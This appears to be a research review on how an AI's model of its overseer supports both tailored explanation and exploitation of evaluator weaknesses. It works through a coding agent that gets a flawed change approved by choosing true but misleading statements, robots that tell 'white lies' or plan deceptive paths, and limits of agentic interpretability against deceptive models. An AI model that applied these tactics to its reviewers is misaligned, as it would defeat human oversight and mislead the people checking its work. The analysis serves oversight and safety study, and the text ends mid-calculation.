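# When an AI models its overseer: fitting explanations to people and exploiting their weaknesses

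## Overseers, explanations and user models

AI systems increasingly produce work that the people responsible for it could not have produced themselves. Those people must decide whether to accept the work, and much of what they know about it comes from an explanation that an AI wrote. An AI explains better when it has some model of what its reader understands, gets wrong and tends to skip. The same model would help it get bad work past that reader. How closely these two uses are connected is an open question in AI safety, and it matters most when the AI knows much more than the person checking its work.

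### A change the reviewer could not have written

Suppose an AI coding agent proposes a change to a company's mail program. Long message threads take several seconds to open, and the change would make them open at once by keeping a ready-made copy of each thread instead of assembling it afresh. A human reviewer must approve the change. She has worked on the phone app for years and knows what customers do with it, but she has only a rough idea of how several servers share memory, which the new code depends on.

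The agent could give its overseer all 1,200 changed lines, with the reason for every lock and expiry time, but she would run out of time before reaching the part that matters. It could also just tell her "faster threads, all tests pass", which is true but wouldn't help her decide. A better explanation would tell her that the program now shows a stored copy, so the desktop may still display a message for up to a minute after someone deletes it on a phone. She can weigh that because she knows whether customers would mind. To write this explanation, the agent has to estimate what she knows about servers and about customers.

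The problem in this invented example is common in real code review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 34% said that at least half the time they had to spend extra effort understanding poorly explained changes, and 27% said they encountered subtly incorrect code that often. For each problem, more respondents reported an increase than a decrease since AI-assisted programming began. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported bug but broke part of how nearly everyone views mail, which the team noticed only after the change was merged. Reviewers also use AI to explain code. Of those who described how they use AI in review, 79% use it to understand the change they are reviewing.

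### The terms, by way of the case

The reviewer is an *overseer* (some of the literature says *evaluator*), a person who must judge an AI's output or plan and can accept, reject or correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring, which requires awareness of what a system is doing and what could go wrong, from intervention, which requires the means to stop or change it. The reviewer can block the change with one click, but monitoring is difficult for her. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) attributed the same difficulty to not having created the code: "my understanding of it is very surface level."

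The agent's *user model* is its representation of her knowledge, goals, misconceptions and habits of judgement. According to *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a realistic model of a user's knowledge has to cover what the user knows about the world in general, the particular domain and the AI system, and has to change as the user learns. The model may be explicit, such as a stored profile recording that she works on the phone app, or implicit, such as a pattern in a language model's internal activity that shifts its answers when she phrases a question as a beginner would.

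An agent's estimate of what its overseer believes about it and its plans is a *second-order model*. For example, the agent may estimate that she thinks it changed only the code that displays messages, when it also rewrote the code that stores them. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, distinguishes this from the AI's estimate of the person's own goals and abilities, and bases his account of explanation on the second-order model. He defines explanation as bringing the person's picture of the AI closer to the truth, a process he calls model reconciliation. He adds that simply handing over everything would not work, because in most realistic tasks a person could not take it in.

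The sentence about deleted messages is an *adaptive explanation*, one whose content, order or level the AI chooses with a user model. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a doctor and a patient ask the same question about a lymphoma, and the dense answer that serves the doctor overwhelms the patient. The paper sets three conditions for a well-fitted answer: it should tell the listener something she does not already know well, build on ideas she already has, and be small enough to absorb in one go. These conditions were made for people who want to learn. An overseer has to give a verdict, so an explanation for her must also include whatever would change that verdict.

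An *evaluator weakness* is a predictable way in which an overseer's judgement departs from the truth. The reviewer has a gap in her expertise, is short of time, and is too easily reassured by a long list of passing tests. The form of an answer can also mislead people. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that long records of an agent's work and confident summaries often hide what a software patch left out. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people judged used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and specifications. They followed the advice more often when they saw that the two sources agreed, even though the study was designed so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed.

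Weaknesses also differ from person to person, so a user model helps anyone trying to exploit them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion most often when the explanation was text (73.3% of cases), while people with AI experience did so most often when it was a bar chart (59.0%). A system that could tell whether a reader had AI experience could therefore make a good guess at which format would lead them to accept a mistake.

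*Exploitation* means choosing an output because it triggers an evaluator weakness. For example, the agent's summary might open with the number of tests passed, call the change a display improvement and omit the minute of stale messages, because summaries like that win approval from this reviewer. Every sentence in it could be true. The system may or may not represent the aim of getting past her. It may have worked out that she never asks about storage. Or training may have rewarded summaries that reviewers approved, until the system favoured test counts over caveats without representing any wish to mislead. The term covers both cases because they serve the reviewer equally badly. *Manipulation*, roughly influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement, is a narrower and more disputed term.

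The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said that independent reasoning mattered more to them than tests or explanations before they approved AI-written changes. But these are self-reports, and one developer told Newman and colleagues that "lots of people just rubber stamp" changes. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers need to examine the verdicts reviewers reach.

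### Approval and discrimination

This section mainly uses two measures. The *approval rate* is the share of outputs that an overseer accepts. *Discrimination* is the share of correct outputs she accepts minus the share of wrong outputs she accepts. An overseer who accepts everything has an approval rate of 100% and a discrimination of zero.

Let the reviewer judge 100 changes, of which 50 are correct and 50 wrong, first without explanations from the agent and then with them.

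| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes accepted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Wrong changes accepted | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Approval rate | 55% | 75% |
| Discrimination | 50 points | 30 points |
| Right verdicts | 75% | 65% |

By approval, the explanations are a success. They got five more good changes into the program, and fifteen more bad ones with them.

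A company that tracked only the approval rate would miss this, because approval also rises when the agent improves. If 90% of the agent's changes were correct and the reviewer judged them exactly as she did without explanations, she would approve 75% of them, the same figure as in the right-hand column. Discrimination would stay at 50 points, since it does not depend on how many changes are correct. But discrimination does not fully measure an explanation's value either. With that better agent, the explanations in the table would raise her share of right verdicts from 79% to 85%, because approving is usually right. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong change does, as the explanations would still double the share of wrong changes that get through.

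A fall in discrimination can itself come about in two ways. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick signals out of noise, separates *sensitivity*, how different good and bad work look to the judge, from the *criterion*, how much evidence she demands before deciding. In its simplest form, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted),

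where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer d′ drops from about 1.37 to 1.03. Had the explanations merely made her readier to say yes, with her eye as sharp as before, accepting 90% of correct changes would have meant accepting about 47% of wrong ones, and discrimination would have slipped only to 43 points. She accepts 60% of them. So roughly 7 of the 20 lost points come from a lower bar and 13 from a poorer view of the work. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the case for measuring the two separately in AI-assisted decisions, since two systems can produce the same accuracy while one of them shifts how much evidence people require.

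In experiments with real people, too, explanations increase agreement without improving judgement. In a used-car experiment with 240 participants, Mishra and colleagues found that showing people what the photographs and the specifications each suggested made them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Adding written explanations increased this further. The explanations still made decisions more accurate, as expected, since three quarters of the advice was right and people followed more of it. Mishra and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which explanations led people to accept more advice without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

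Explanations can also make an overseer reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models oversee another model's restaurant recommendations, and varied how thoroughly each recommendation's accompanying account described the model's checking. The overseers caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail, but as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Its low approval rate would have been a misleading sign of careful oversight. These overseers were models and could always see the evidence of each error, so the result does not carry over directly to a tired person reading code she half understands.

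### The dual-use claim

The idea that explaining and exploiting draw on the same capability came up in two fields at about the same time. In human-aware planning, which designs machines to plan around what their human partners know and expect, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, called openness to manipulation the "obvious outcome" of an AI that models a person's mental state, even if the AI has no malicious intent. In AI safety, Kumar and Garrabrant warned in 2019 that people would find it harder to audit a system that models them, and wrote that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

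"Very close" can mean more than one thing. On the *strong form* of the claim, the capability is the same and only the aim differs. An agent that can work out that the reviewer needs the sentence about deleted messages can also work out which sentence to drop to mislead her. Even facts that seem useful only for deception have an honest use. For example, if she stops reading after the first paragraph, a deceptive agent can use that fact to hide the problem in the second, while an honest agent can use it to make sure she sees the problem. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, leans towards this view when it describes the ability to infer others' beliefs as supporting prediction, coordination and manipulation, though this does not establish that all three need the same knowledge in the same amount.

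On the *weak form*, the two partly overlap, and this view also has some support. To get a bad change accepted, the agent has to predict only the reviewer's verdict, but to explain the change, it has to predict what she will understand, which is much harder. A misleading summary has to survive whatever she checks, so writing one requires knowledge of her habits that an honest summary doesn't. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) grants that modelling other minds enables both beneficial and harmful capabilities, but still hopes for progress on skills that favour honest communication. Its examples are trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. These are useful because they make honesty easier to check, but none of them is a user model, so they support the weak form only indirectly.

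If the strong form is right, any limit on what an AI may know about its overseer reduces its ability to explain things to her as much as its ability to exploit her. If the weak form is right, a designer might let the AI keep the knowledge that explanations need and withhold some of the rest. Argument alone will not settle which form is right. Researchers would need to give an AI more information about a person and measure whether its ability to teach her and its ability to mislead her improve equally.

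## How an AI fits an explanation to its listener

Before researchers can compare how well an AI teaches a person with how well it misleads her, they need to know what the AI does with information about her. To explain its change to the mail-program reviewer, the coding agent has to collect evidence about her, estimate what she knows and what she has wrong, choose what to tell her and at what level, check whether she understood, and revise its explanation. A system can be good at one of these steps and bad at another.

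### From evidence to revision

The system's evidence about a reviewer includes what she has said about her background, the questions she asks, the mistakes she makes and, if the system has a memory, earlier sessions. Mistakes are often the most useful evidence because a wrong answer can point to a specific wrong belief. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) gives the example of a student who multiplies 1/5 by 2/5 and gets 2/5, probably because he kept the common denominator, as one does when adding. Another student multiplies correctly but applies the multiplication rule when adding. Both are bad at fractions, but the first should see more multiplication examples and the second more addition examples.

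Estimates of what a learner knows vary in detail. Item response theory, a standard tool in exam design, sums up a student's skill in one number. Knowledge tracing keeps a separate, changing estimate for each of a fixed set of skills. Ross and Andreas try to infer all of the student's beliefs about the subject. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) reports that combining language models with knowledge tracing gives better estimates in dialogue than knowledge tracing alone.

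A coarse estimate of what the listener knows limits how the agent can adapt its explanation. If it knows only that the reviewer is a beginner with servers, it can use plainer words. It has to guess that she thinks a deletion reaches every device at once to see that she needs the sentence about deleted messages.

The agent could check her understanding by asking her to predict what the desktop will show after a customer deletes a message on his phone. If she says the message will disappear immediately, her mistake shows what the agent should explain next. Asking whether the explanation made sense would reveal less, because she might say yes even if she didn't understand it.

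Even a test like this is hard to score. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) had language models tutor simulated students in maths and then set each student a new problem. When scoring required an exact match with the right answer, 42.1% of the dialogues counted as successes. When a language model also gave credit for paraphrases and sound reasoning, 81.3% of the same dialogues did. Human markers agreed closely with the more generous scores on a sample of 200 dialogues, so exact matching probably missed a lot of understanding.

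### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching turns the choice of what to show someone into a calculation. The teacher assumes that the learner has several possible rules in mind, believes each to some degree, and updates those beliefs with every example according to Bayes' rule:

p(h | examples) ∝ p(h) × p(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, h)

Here h is a rule she might believe, and p(h), her *prior*, is how strongly she believes it at the start. Each example pairs an input x with its correct output y. The teacher knows the true rule, h*, and picks the example that will leave her believing it most strongly:

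next example = the (x, y) that maximises p(h* | examples so far, x, y)

One case in Ross and Andreas involves a function that treats whole numbers differently depending on whether they pass a test. Suppose the function accepts every number greater than 2, and the learner thinks it accepts only those greater than 4. Showing her that it accepts 7 or rejects 1 won't help, because both rules predict those results. She needs to see that it accepts 3 or 4, since her rule predicts that it rejects them.

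Suppose she gives the true rule a 10% chance and the false one 90%, and assumes that one example in twenty contains a misprint. Seeing 7 accepted leaves the true rule at 10%. Seeing 3 accepted raises it to 68%, because the true rule now has a weight of 0.1 × 0.95 and the false one 0.9 × 0.05. If she then sees 4 accepted, it rises to 98%. But neither 3 nor 4 would change the mind of someone who started out believing "greater than 1", so the teacher should show that person that the function rejects 2.

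So the best example depends on the learner's prior, which a real teacher doesn't know.

### Teaching someone whose misconception is unknown

Ross and Andreas built a teacher called ATOM to deal with this problem. In each round, the teacher shows an input, the student guesses the output, and the teacher reveals the right answer. ATOM then finds the type of student that best explains all the guesses so far and chooses the next example by the formula above, as if the student were of that type.

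The researchers first tested ATOM on simulated students learning fractions, English past tenses and number functions. Each student started with one of several planted gaps or misconceptions. ATOM did almost as well as a teacher that knew from the start which one the student had. GPT-4, instructed to work this out and teach accordingly, did better than a random choice of examples but worse than ATOM, and worse than a Bayesian teacher that guessed once and never revised the guess. The simulated students reasoned exactly as ATOM assumes students do, which gave it an advantage it would not have with people.

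GPT-4 also got worse at identifying a student's type in the function task as it saw more examples. It chose correctly between two types 64% of the time after ten examples and 53% after forty, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ross and Andreas suspect that it gave too much weight to recent answers. By the end, most students had learned the function, so their correct answers no longer showed what they had once got wrong.

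The results with people were more surprising. Participants had ten minutes to work out a mystery function, after a hint that planted one of two false beliefs. ATOM and GPT-4 both taught them better than random examples did, although only participants with a false belief about when the function applies clearly benefited. ATOM identified the planted belief 71% of the time and GPT-4 only 53%, yet the two taught about equally well. One possible reason is that GPT-4 tended to begin with small numbers, which people find easier to work with. It seems to have made up for knowing little about the individual by knowing something about people in general. (Saha and colleagues had studied a related question in 2023 with language models as both teachers and students.)

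A wrong estimate of the listener can also be worse than no estimate. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023), an artificial teacher watched an artificial learner look for a key and a door in a small grid. The teacher inferred which door the learner wanted and how far it could see, then chose a demonstration for a larger grid. The scoring penalized longer demonstrations, so showing everything scored badly.

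When the teacher had an exact model of learners' behaviour and watched a full episode, it taught learners with limited sight about as well as a teacher that knew everything about them. Teachers that picked one demonstration for all learners did at most half as well with this group. But when the teacher had only a rough model of learners' behaviour and saw just ten moves, it misread the learners and did worse than a teacher that chose the demonstration that was best on average. An AI that has seen little of its overseer may therefore do better to write for a typical overseer.

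### How well current models judge a listener

Recent tests suggest that language models' general knowledge of people is patchier than the GPT-4 result implies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and college-admission exams, then compared the ratings with real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean that a model ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty as the students' results did. GPT-4.1 reached 0.44 and the newer GPT-5 only 0.34. Advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were for students. Having the models role-play students of different abilities, and averaging the estimates, raised the mean correlation only to 0.35.

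An overseer is one particular person, and the AI can learn about her directly. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) tested whether models could place a person on a five-level scale from novice to expert on the topic of her question. From the question alone, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4-Pro were right 16 to 22% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. When the paper's system first asked an average of about 1.2 questions, accuracy with human participants rose to between 56 and 77%.

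Both figures may partly reflect the experiment's design. The queries came from exam datasets and the experimenters assigned the levels separately, so the wording could hardly have revealed the level. The participants were also playing a role, with a list of the concepts someone at their level should know. Real overseers may be less consistent, or may overstate what they know.

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had forty students put 1,270 queries on chemistry, computing and business to a chatbot and rate their own expertise on each. Given ten of a student's earlier queries and ratings, GPT-4.1 estimated the student's expertise from the text of a query with an average error of 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Adding the student's typing rhythm, such as pauses and corrections around technical terms, cut the error to 0.40. The best earlier method the researchers tried had an error of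 1.16, but that is a weak comparison. About half the queries came from self-described novices, so always answering "novice" would have given an error of about 0.95.

The students also preferred answers written for their level, rating them 4.36 out of 5 against 3.71 for the standard ones. Those answers used the level each student had reported, so the ratings do not test how well the system estimates a student's level. The ratings also measure satisfaction, and an overseer can be satisfied with an explanation that leaves her unable to spot a mistake.

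It is easier to recognise that a listener is a beginner than to find out what she has misunderstood. The best of the five tutors that Lee and colleagues tested identified a student's misconception from a list of 55 in 54.5% of cases, which is far above chance but would still leave a tutor working on the wrong problem almost half the time. More evidence did not always help. On a dataset that mixed right and wrong answers, the tutors recognised 44% of the correct answers as correct when they saw only the student's last reply, but 20% when they saw the whole conversation.

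Lee and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis affects how well a tutor teaches. They gave tutors the student's real misconception, a different one of the same broad type, or no diagnosis. The simulated students then solved the new problem in 76.6% of cases after the right diagnosis, 80.8% after the wrong one and 78.5% after none. None of these differences was statistically significant. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the students may have overcome their misconceptions after any reasonable lesson. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct. It also tested only five tutors, all of them small open models.

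Other work also finds that models don't always act on what they know about a student. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 struggled to adjust their teaching to students' errors and to the skills a problem required. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tested 11 models on cases involving students with learning and behavioural difficulties. The models were better at picking a suitable strategy from a list than at writing a reply that fitted the student, and the strongest met a given marking criterion in only 55.8% of open-ended cases. If larger models have the same trouble, giving an AI more information about its overseer may improve its explanations less than expected.

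### Agentic interpretability

Some researchers want to use this kind of adaptation in the study of AI itself. Interpretability research tries to work out how AI models produce their outputs, usually by examining their internals. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposes *agentic interpretability*, in which the model actively helps a person form a better mental model of the AI. It does this over several turns of conversation, by building and using a mental model of that person.

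The definition has three components. The first is proactive assistance, which means the AI offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for the right question. The second is multi-turn interaction, which makes it possible to notice misunderstandings. The third is a mutual mental model, in which the AI keeps track of what the person knows and gets wrong, while the person learns how the AI works.

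In one imagined example, an AI has discovered chess ideas that no human knows. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and it sets her puzzles slightly harder than she can solve alone. To test whether she has learned an idea, researchers could ask her to predict how the AI would apply it to a new position.

Kim and colleagues argue that an AI needs a model of its user. They imagine an AI that tries hard to explain but has no idea what the person wants or knows. For a simple concept, it could use a lot of computation to produce one excellent answer. For anything complicated, it would have to get lucky or include everything, and the person would have to keep repeating that she doesn't know, for example, string theory. They also point out that human teams work better when members understand one another.

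This is a good reason for an AI to know something about its listener, but a weaker reason for it to build a detailed or lasting profile. GPT-4 taught Ross and Andreas's participants fairly well even though it could barely tell which misconception they had, and Cao and Huang's system learned a lot from one or two questions. How much the AI needs to know probably depends on how far the subject is from what people usually understand, and superhuman chess is very far from that.

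Kim and colleagues concede that their method, agentic interpretability, depends on a cooperative model. They write that it may not be the right tool if a model deceives people successfully, because a conversation can miss important behaviour that the model is hiding. They recommend inspecting a model's internals directly for high-stakes safety work such as auditing for deception. They also note that a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways even when it has no hidden aim. They argue for going ahead anyway because most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception when the paper was written, and they think people should use this time to learn from them.

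They do suggest a partial remedy called "open-model surgery". Researchers would alter a model's internals while questioning it, for instance by cutting a connection or amplifying some activity, and ask it to explain what changed. They compare this to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers can observe directly. They argue that long questioning makes a false story harder to maintain even without the surgery.

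They have not tried this proposal, and another passage in their paper points to a difficulty. Models often do not know why they behave as they do, so a model that gives a wrong account of its altered internals may be mistaken rather than lying. Researchers would need some other way to tell which it is. They would also have to understand the altered part well enough to recognise a false explanation of it.

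Kim and colleagues also suggest that the model write a report at the end of the conversation, which people can check, share and improve. This is their reply to a different objection, that a private conversation leaves nothing for others to examine or agree on. The report might also help a little against deception, because colleagues with different blind spots could notice problems that one reader would miss. But if the model writes the report, it can omit whatever it left out of the conversation.

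### What the finished user model contains

By the end of this process the agent may hold a good deal of information about the reviewer, either in a written profile or only in internal activity that researchers would need probes to read. Cao and Huang's system records what a person knows, what kind of information she relies on, how she filters it, how she decides and how involved she feels. Grislain and colleagues add her goal and what she can see. A user model of an overseer must also include her beliefs about the AI and her earlier verdicts.

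Student models are already commonly used to predict mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes knowledge-tracing systems that forecast a student's future misconceptions. None of the experiments above tested such forecasts on overseers, so the entries in the last column of the table are expectations based on the content of each item.

| Item in the user model | How it helps the agent explain the mail change | Would it predict her mistakes? |
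|---|---|---|
| Goals | Start with what customers will notice | Little, on its own |
| Preferred wording and format | Write "stored copy" instead of "cache" | Partly: some formats make a wrong suggestion more persuasive to her |
| Knowledge of each topic | Explain shared server memory and skip the phone app | Yes: she may miss faults in the server code |
| Misconceptions | Correct her belief that deletions reach every device at once | Yes: she may accept a false claim that fits this belief |
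| What she has seen of the work | Point her to the storage code she has not opened | Yes: she can't object to a fault she has not seen |
| Attention and time | Put the one-minute delay in the first paragraph | Yes: she may miss a problem further down |
| How she decides, and how involved she feels | Give her a concrete case to work through | Yes: she may approve on a general impression when rushed or detached |
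| Beliefs about the AI and its plan (the second-order model) | Tell her that the change also affects storage | Yes: she won't check for changes she thinks the agent did not make |
| Earlier answers and verdicts | Reuse explanations that led her to correct predictions | Yes: they show which kinds of error she has approved before |

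## One user model, two objectives

If the coding agent knows that the reviewer cannot read server logs, it can explain a worrying log entry to her, or it can give her the raw entry and let her overlook it. Researchers who build planning software for robots have described both kinds of behaviour mathematically. In some of their systems, dropping one condition or changing one sign turns a system that informs a person into one that misleads her.

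### Explaining a detour

Kambhampati describes a robot searching a damaged building while a human commander directs it from elsewhere. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest path, so it takes a longer one, which looks like a mistake to the commander because her map doesn't show the debris. The robot could clear the debris and follow the path she expects, but that may be slow or impossible. Or it could take the detour and tell her that the path is blocked. That fact is enough for her to make sense of the detour without the whole updated map.

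Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this into a search problem. They treat the robot's model of the task, M_R, and the person's model, M_H, as lists of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The robot's plan π is the cheapest one in M_R but not in M_H. An explanation E is a set of edits to M_H, and the algorithm looks for the smallest set that removes the disagreement:

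minimise |E| such that π is a cheapest plan in M_H + E

Every edit must also agree with the robot's model, M_R. The algorithm may add a fact to the person's model only if M_R contains it, and remove one only if M_R lacks it.

The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user whose model of the robot includes none of this will think that tucking is a wasted step. The algorithm tells her only that driving requires a tucked arm, because that is enough to make the plan look right to her.

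She still has false beliefs about the robot. If she later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, the same plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true fact can undo it in this way. Here, a monotonic explanation would also have to include the fact that tucking lowers the torso.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati drop the condition that edits must be true. In their version of the rescue story, rubble in several places forces the robot to take a winding route. No single pile explains the route, so to explain it truthfully, the robot would have to list every pile. But it could also explain the whole route by falsely saying that a certain door is blocked. They call this a white lie, and the same search can find it once it is allowed to use statements the robot knows are false.

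The unrestricted search can return every honest explanation as well as many dishonest ones, so its shortest answer is never longer than the shortest honest answer and is sometimes shorter. A robot built to give the shortest explanation, whether or not it is true, would lie whenever a lie was shorter than every honest explanation.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that lying requires searching many more possibilities, so telling the truth may be easier to compute. In the Fetch example there are only eight sets of true edits. If the robot could change any of 20 facts, there would be over a million sets. This extra computation is a weak safeguard against lying, because a search that tries small changes first may find a short lie long before it has checked most of the sets.

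A true explanation can also be short. The robot could say that the left and right parts of the building don't connect in the upper half of the map, which is accurate even though the robot did not reason that way when it planned its route. Chakraborti and Kambhampati described these cases to 147 people, and only 15% of those who imagined a human teammate objected to this kind of summary. Participants were split on misleading a teammate for the team's benefit, with most clearly for or clearly against it. Sreedharan and colleagues raise the practical objection that a robot telling such a lie may be wrong about what is best, for example because of a faulty sensor. A commander who has heard a false reason for the route would have trouble noticing the mistake.

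True edits can mislead too. Suppose a collapsed wall has opened a short way through the building, but the robot takes a long route that passes its charging point. It correctly tells the commander that the usual path is blocked but doesn't mention the opening, so the long route looks best on her updated map. The 2017 definition excludes this case only because it starts from a plan that is optimal in the robot's own model. Requiring monotonic explanations, which further true edits can't overturn, would also rule out any plan that is suboptimal in that model. Here, the long route would stop looking best once the commander learned about the opening.

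Even when its plan is good, the robot may be able to choose between explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several shortest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are formally equivalent. A designer could have the robot pick the one people understand best or the one they are most likely to accept.

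### Clear to one observer, misleading to another

People also learn about a robot's plans by watching it move. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, score a path by how early and how confidently an observer can tell where the robot is going:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

illegibility = ∫ [1 − P(true goal | path up to t)] × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

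Here P is the probability the observer gives to the robot's real destination after watching it until time t, and T is the time the robot arrives. The factor T − t gives more weight to her earlier beliefs. The two scores always add up to 1.

The user model predicts P. It assumes that the observer expects robots to move efficiently, so the more of a detour the path so far would be on the way to a destination, the less likely she thinks that destination is. Suppose she initially thinks two destinations are equally likely. If the path so far adds no cost to reaching one and one unit of cost to reaching the other, she now gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A robot can use this prediction to make its path legible, by bending away from the wrong destinations early, or deceptive, by heading for a wrong destination and turning late.

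The researchers' planner, DUBIOUS, handles several observers at once. Each observer can see part of the area and has a "motive" M between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). DUBIOUS looks for the path with the highest total of M × legibility for friendly observers and |M| × illegibility for hostile ones. Because legibility and illegibility add up to 1, this is the same as maximising the sum of M × legibility over all observers, so informing an observer and withholding information from her are the same problem with the sign of M reversed.

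To solve it, DUBIOUS either steers towards a decoy destination while a hostile observer is watching or tries to stay out of her sight. In one simulated test, a friendly and a hostile observer had partly overlapping views:

| Path | Legibility to the friendly observer | Legibility to the hostile observer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 (she never sees the robot) |

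Low legibility does not show that an observer believes something false. A separate score measured how strongly the hostile observer believed in the decoy destination. The decoy path scored 0.021, and the straight line, which kept the robot in her view for longer, scored 0.057. A deceived overseer might approve a plan that a confused one might question or reject. The observers in these tests were equations, so the results don't show how well such paths would inform or fool real people.

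DUBIOUS could treat the two observers so differently because they saw different parts of the path. In another test, a mildly hostile observer could see everything the friendly one saw, and DUBIOUS planned a path that was less legible to the friendly observer than a straight line (0.390 against 0.431). With only one overseer there is no such conflict, and the sign of M determines whether the planner informs her.

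Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, found a similar symmetry in planning whole tasks. Their observer knows which goals the robot might have but gets only partial information about its actions. The robot's plan must leave the observer with at most *j* possible goals if the observer is cooperative, and at least *k* if it is an adversary. One algorithm handles both cases, with changes only to the test for when to stop and the estimate that guides the search.

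For example, an observer may know that a robot is building either a chair or a table, but see only what kind of part it is holding. If the robot picks up a seat first, she knows it is building a chair, but if it picks up a leg, she can't tell yet. Hiding a goal can be legitimate, since a system may need to protect private information from an eavesdropper.

A year later the same researchers combined the two aims. In an example from *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019), there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. An ally can tell which factory each loaded package came from, but an adversary can't. If the truck loads both packages from A, the ally knows exactly which pair it is carrying, while the adversary can't rule out any of the six possible pairs. If it takes one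 from each factory, the ally still has four pairs to choose from. Planning this requires knowing what each observer can detect, and the trick would fail if both could detect the same things.

### Three true statements

An AI that reports to an overseer can get a similar effect by choosing what to tell her. Suppose the mail agent's plan has a fault that sometimes brings deleted messages back. The agent knows about the fault, but the tests don't cover it. The reviewer is initially 50% sure that the plan is sound, and she approves a plan if she is more than 55% sure. The agent can show her one of three true statements. Its user model contains estimates of how often she would expect each statement to be true of sound plans and of flawed plans.

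| True statement | Expected if the plan is sound | Expected if it is flawed | Her belief afterwards that it is sound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests passed" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Approve |
| A raw log line showing the fault, which she cannot read | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Reject |
| The same fault in plain words | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 | Reject |

Since she starts at 50%, her new belief is the first number divided by the sum of the two. For "all tests passed", that is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

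An honest explainer picks the statement that brings the overseer's belief closest to the truth, as in Bayesian teaching. The plan is flawed, so the explainer tells her about the flaw in plain words. An exploiter picks the statement that makes her most confident that the plan is sound, so it tells her that all tests passed. Both use the same estimates of what she knows and how she will react, and neither tells her anything false.

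If the plan were sound, both would tell her that all tests passed. Nobody could distinguish them by watching how they explain good plans.

A rule that the AI must disclose every fault would not be enough. The exploiter could comply with it by showing her the test results and the log line together. She can't read the log, so her belief would stay at 0.60 and she would approve. If the AI instead showed her the test results and described the fault in plain words, her belief would fall to 0.13.

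The honest explainer also needs the right objective. If its objective were only a correct verdict, it could show the overseer just the log line, and she would reject the plan without learning what was wrong with it. Aiming for a correct belief is also a problem, because some sound plans have a harmless oddity that looks like a fault, and an AI trying to convince her of the truth might leave it out. The later discussion of manipulation covers whether that omission is acceptable.

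The exploiter only has to know that "all tests passed" will take the reviewer above 55%, which fits the weak form of the dual-use claim. If she required 65%, the test results would no longer be enough, and the exploiter would have to learn more about her to find something that was.

Her trust in the AI can give it that. Suppose she believes that the AI reports a fault 80% of the time when there is one. If it tells her only that all tests passed, she takes its silence about faults as further good news:

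0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.88

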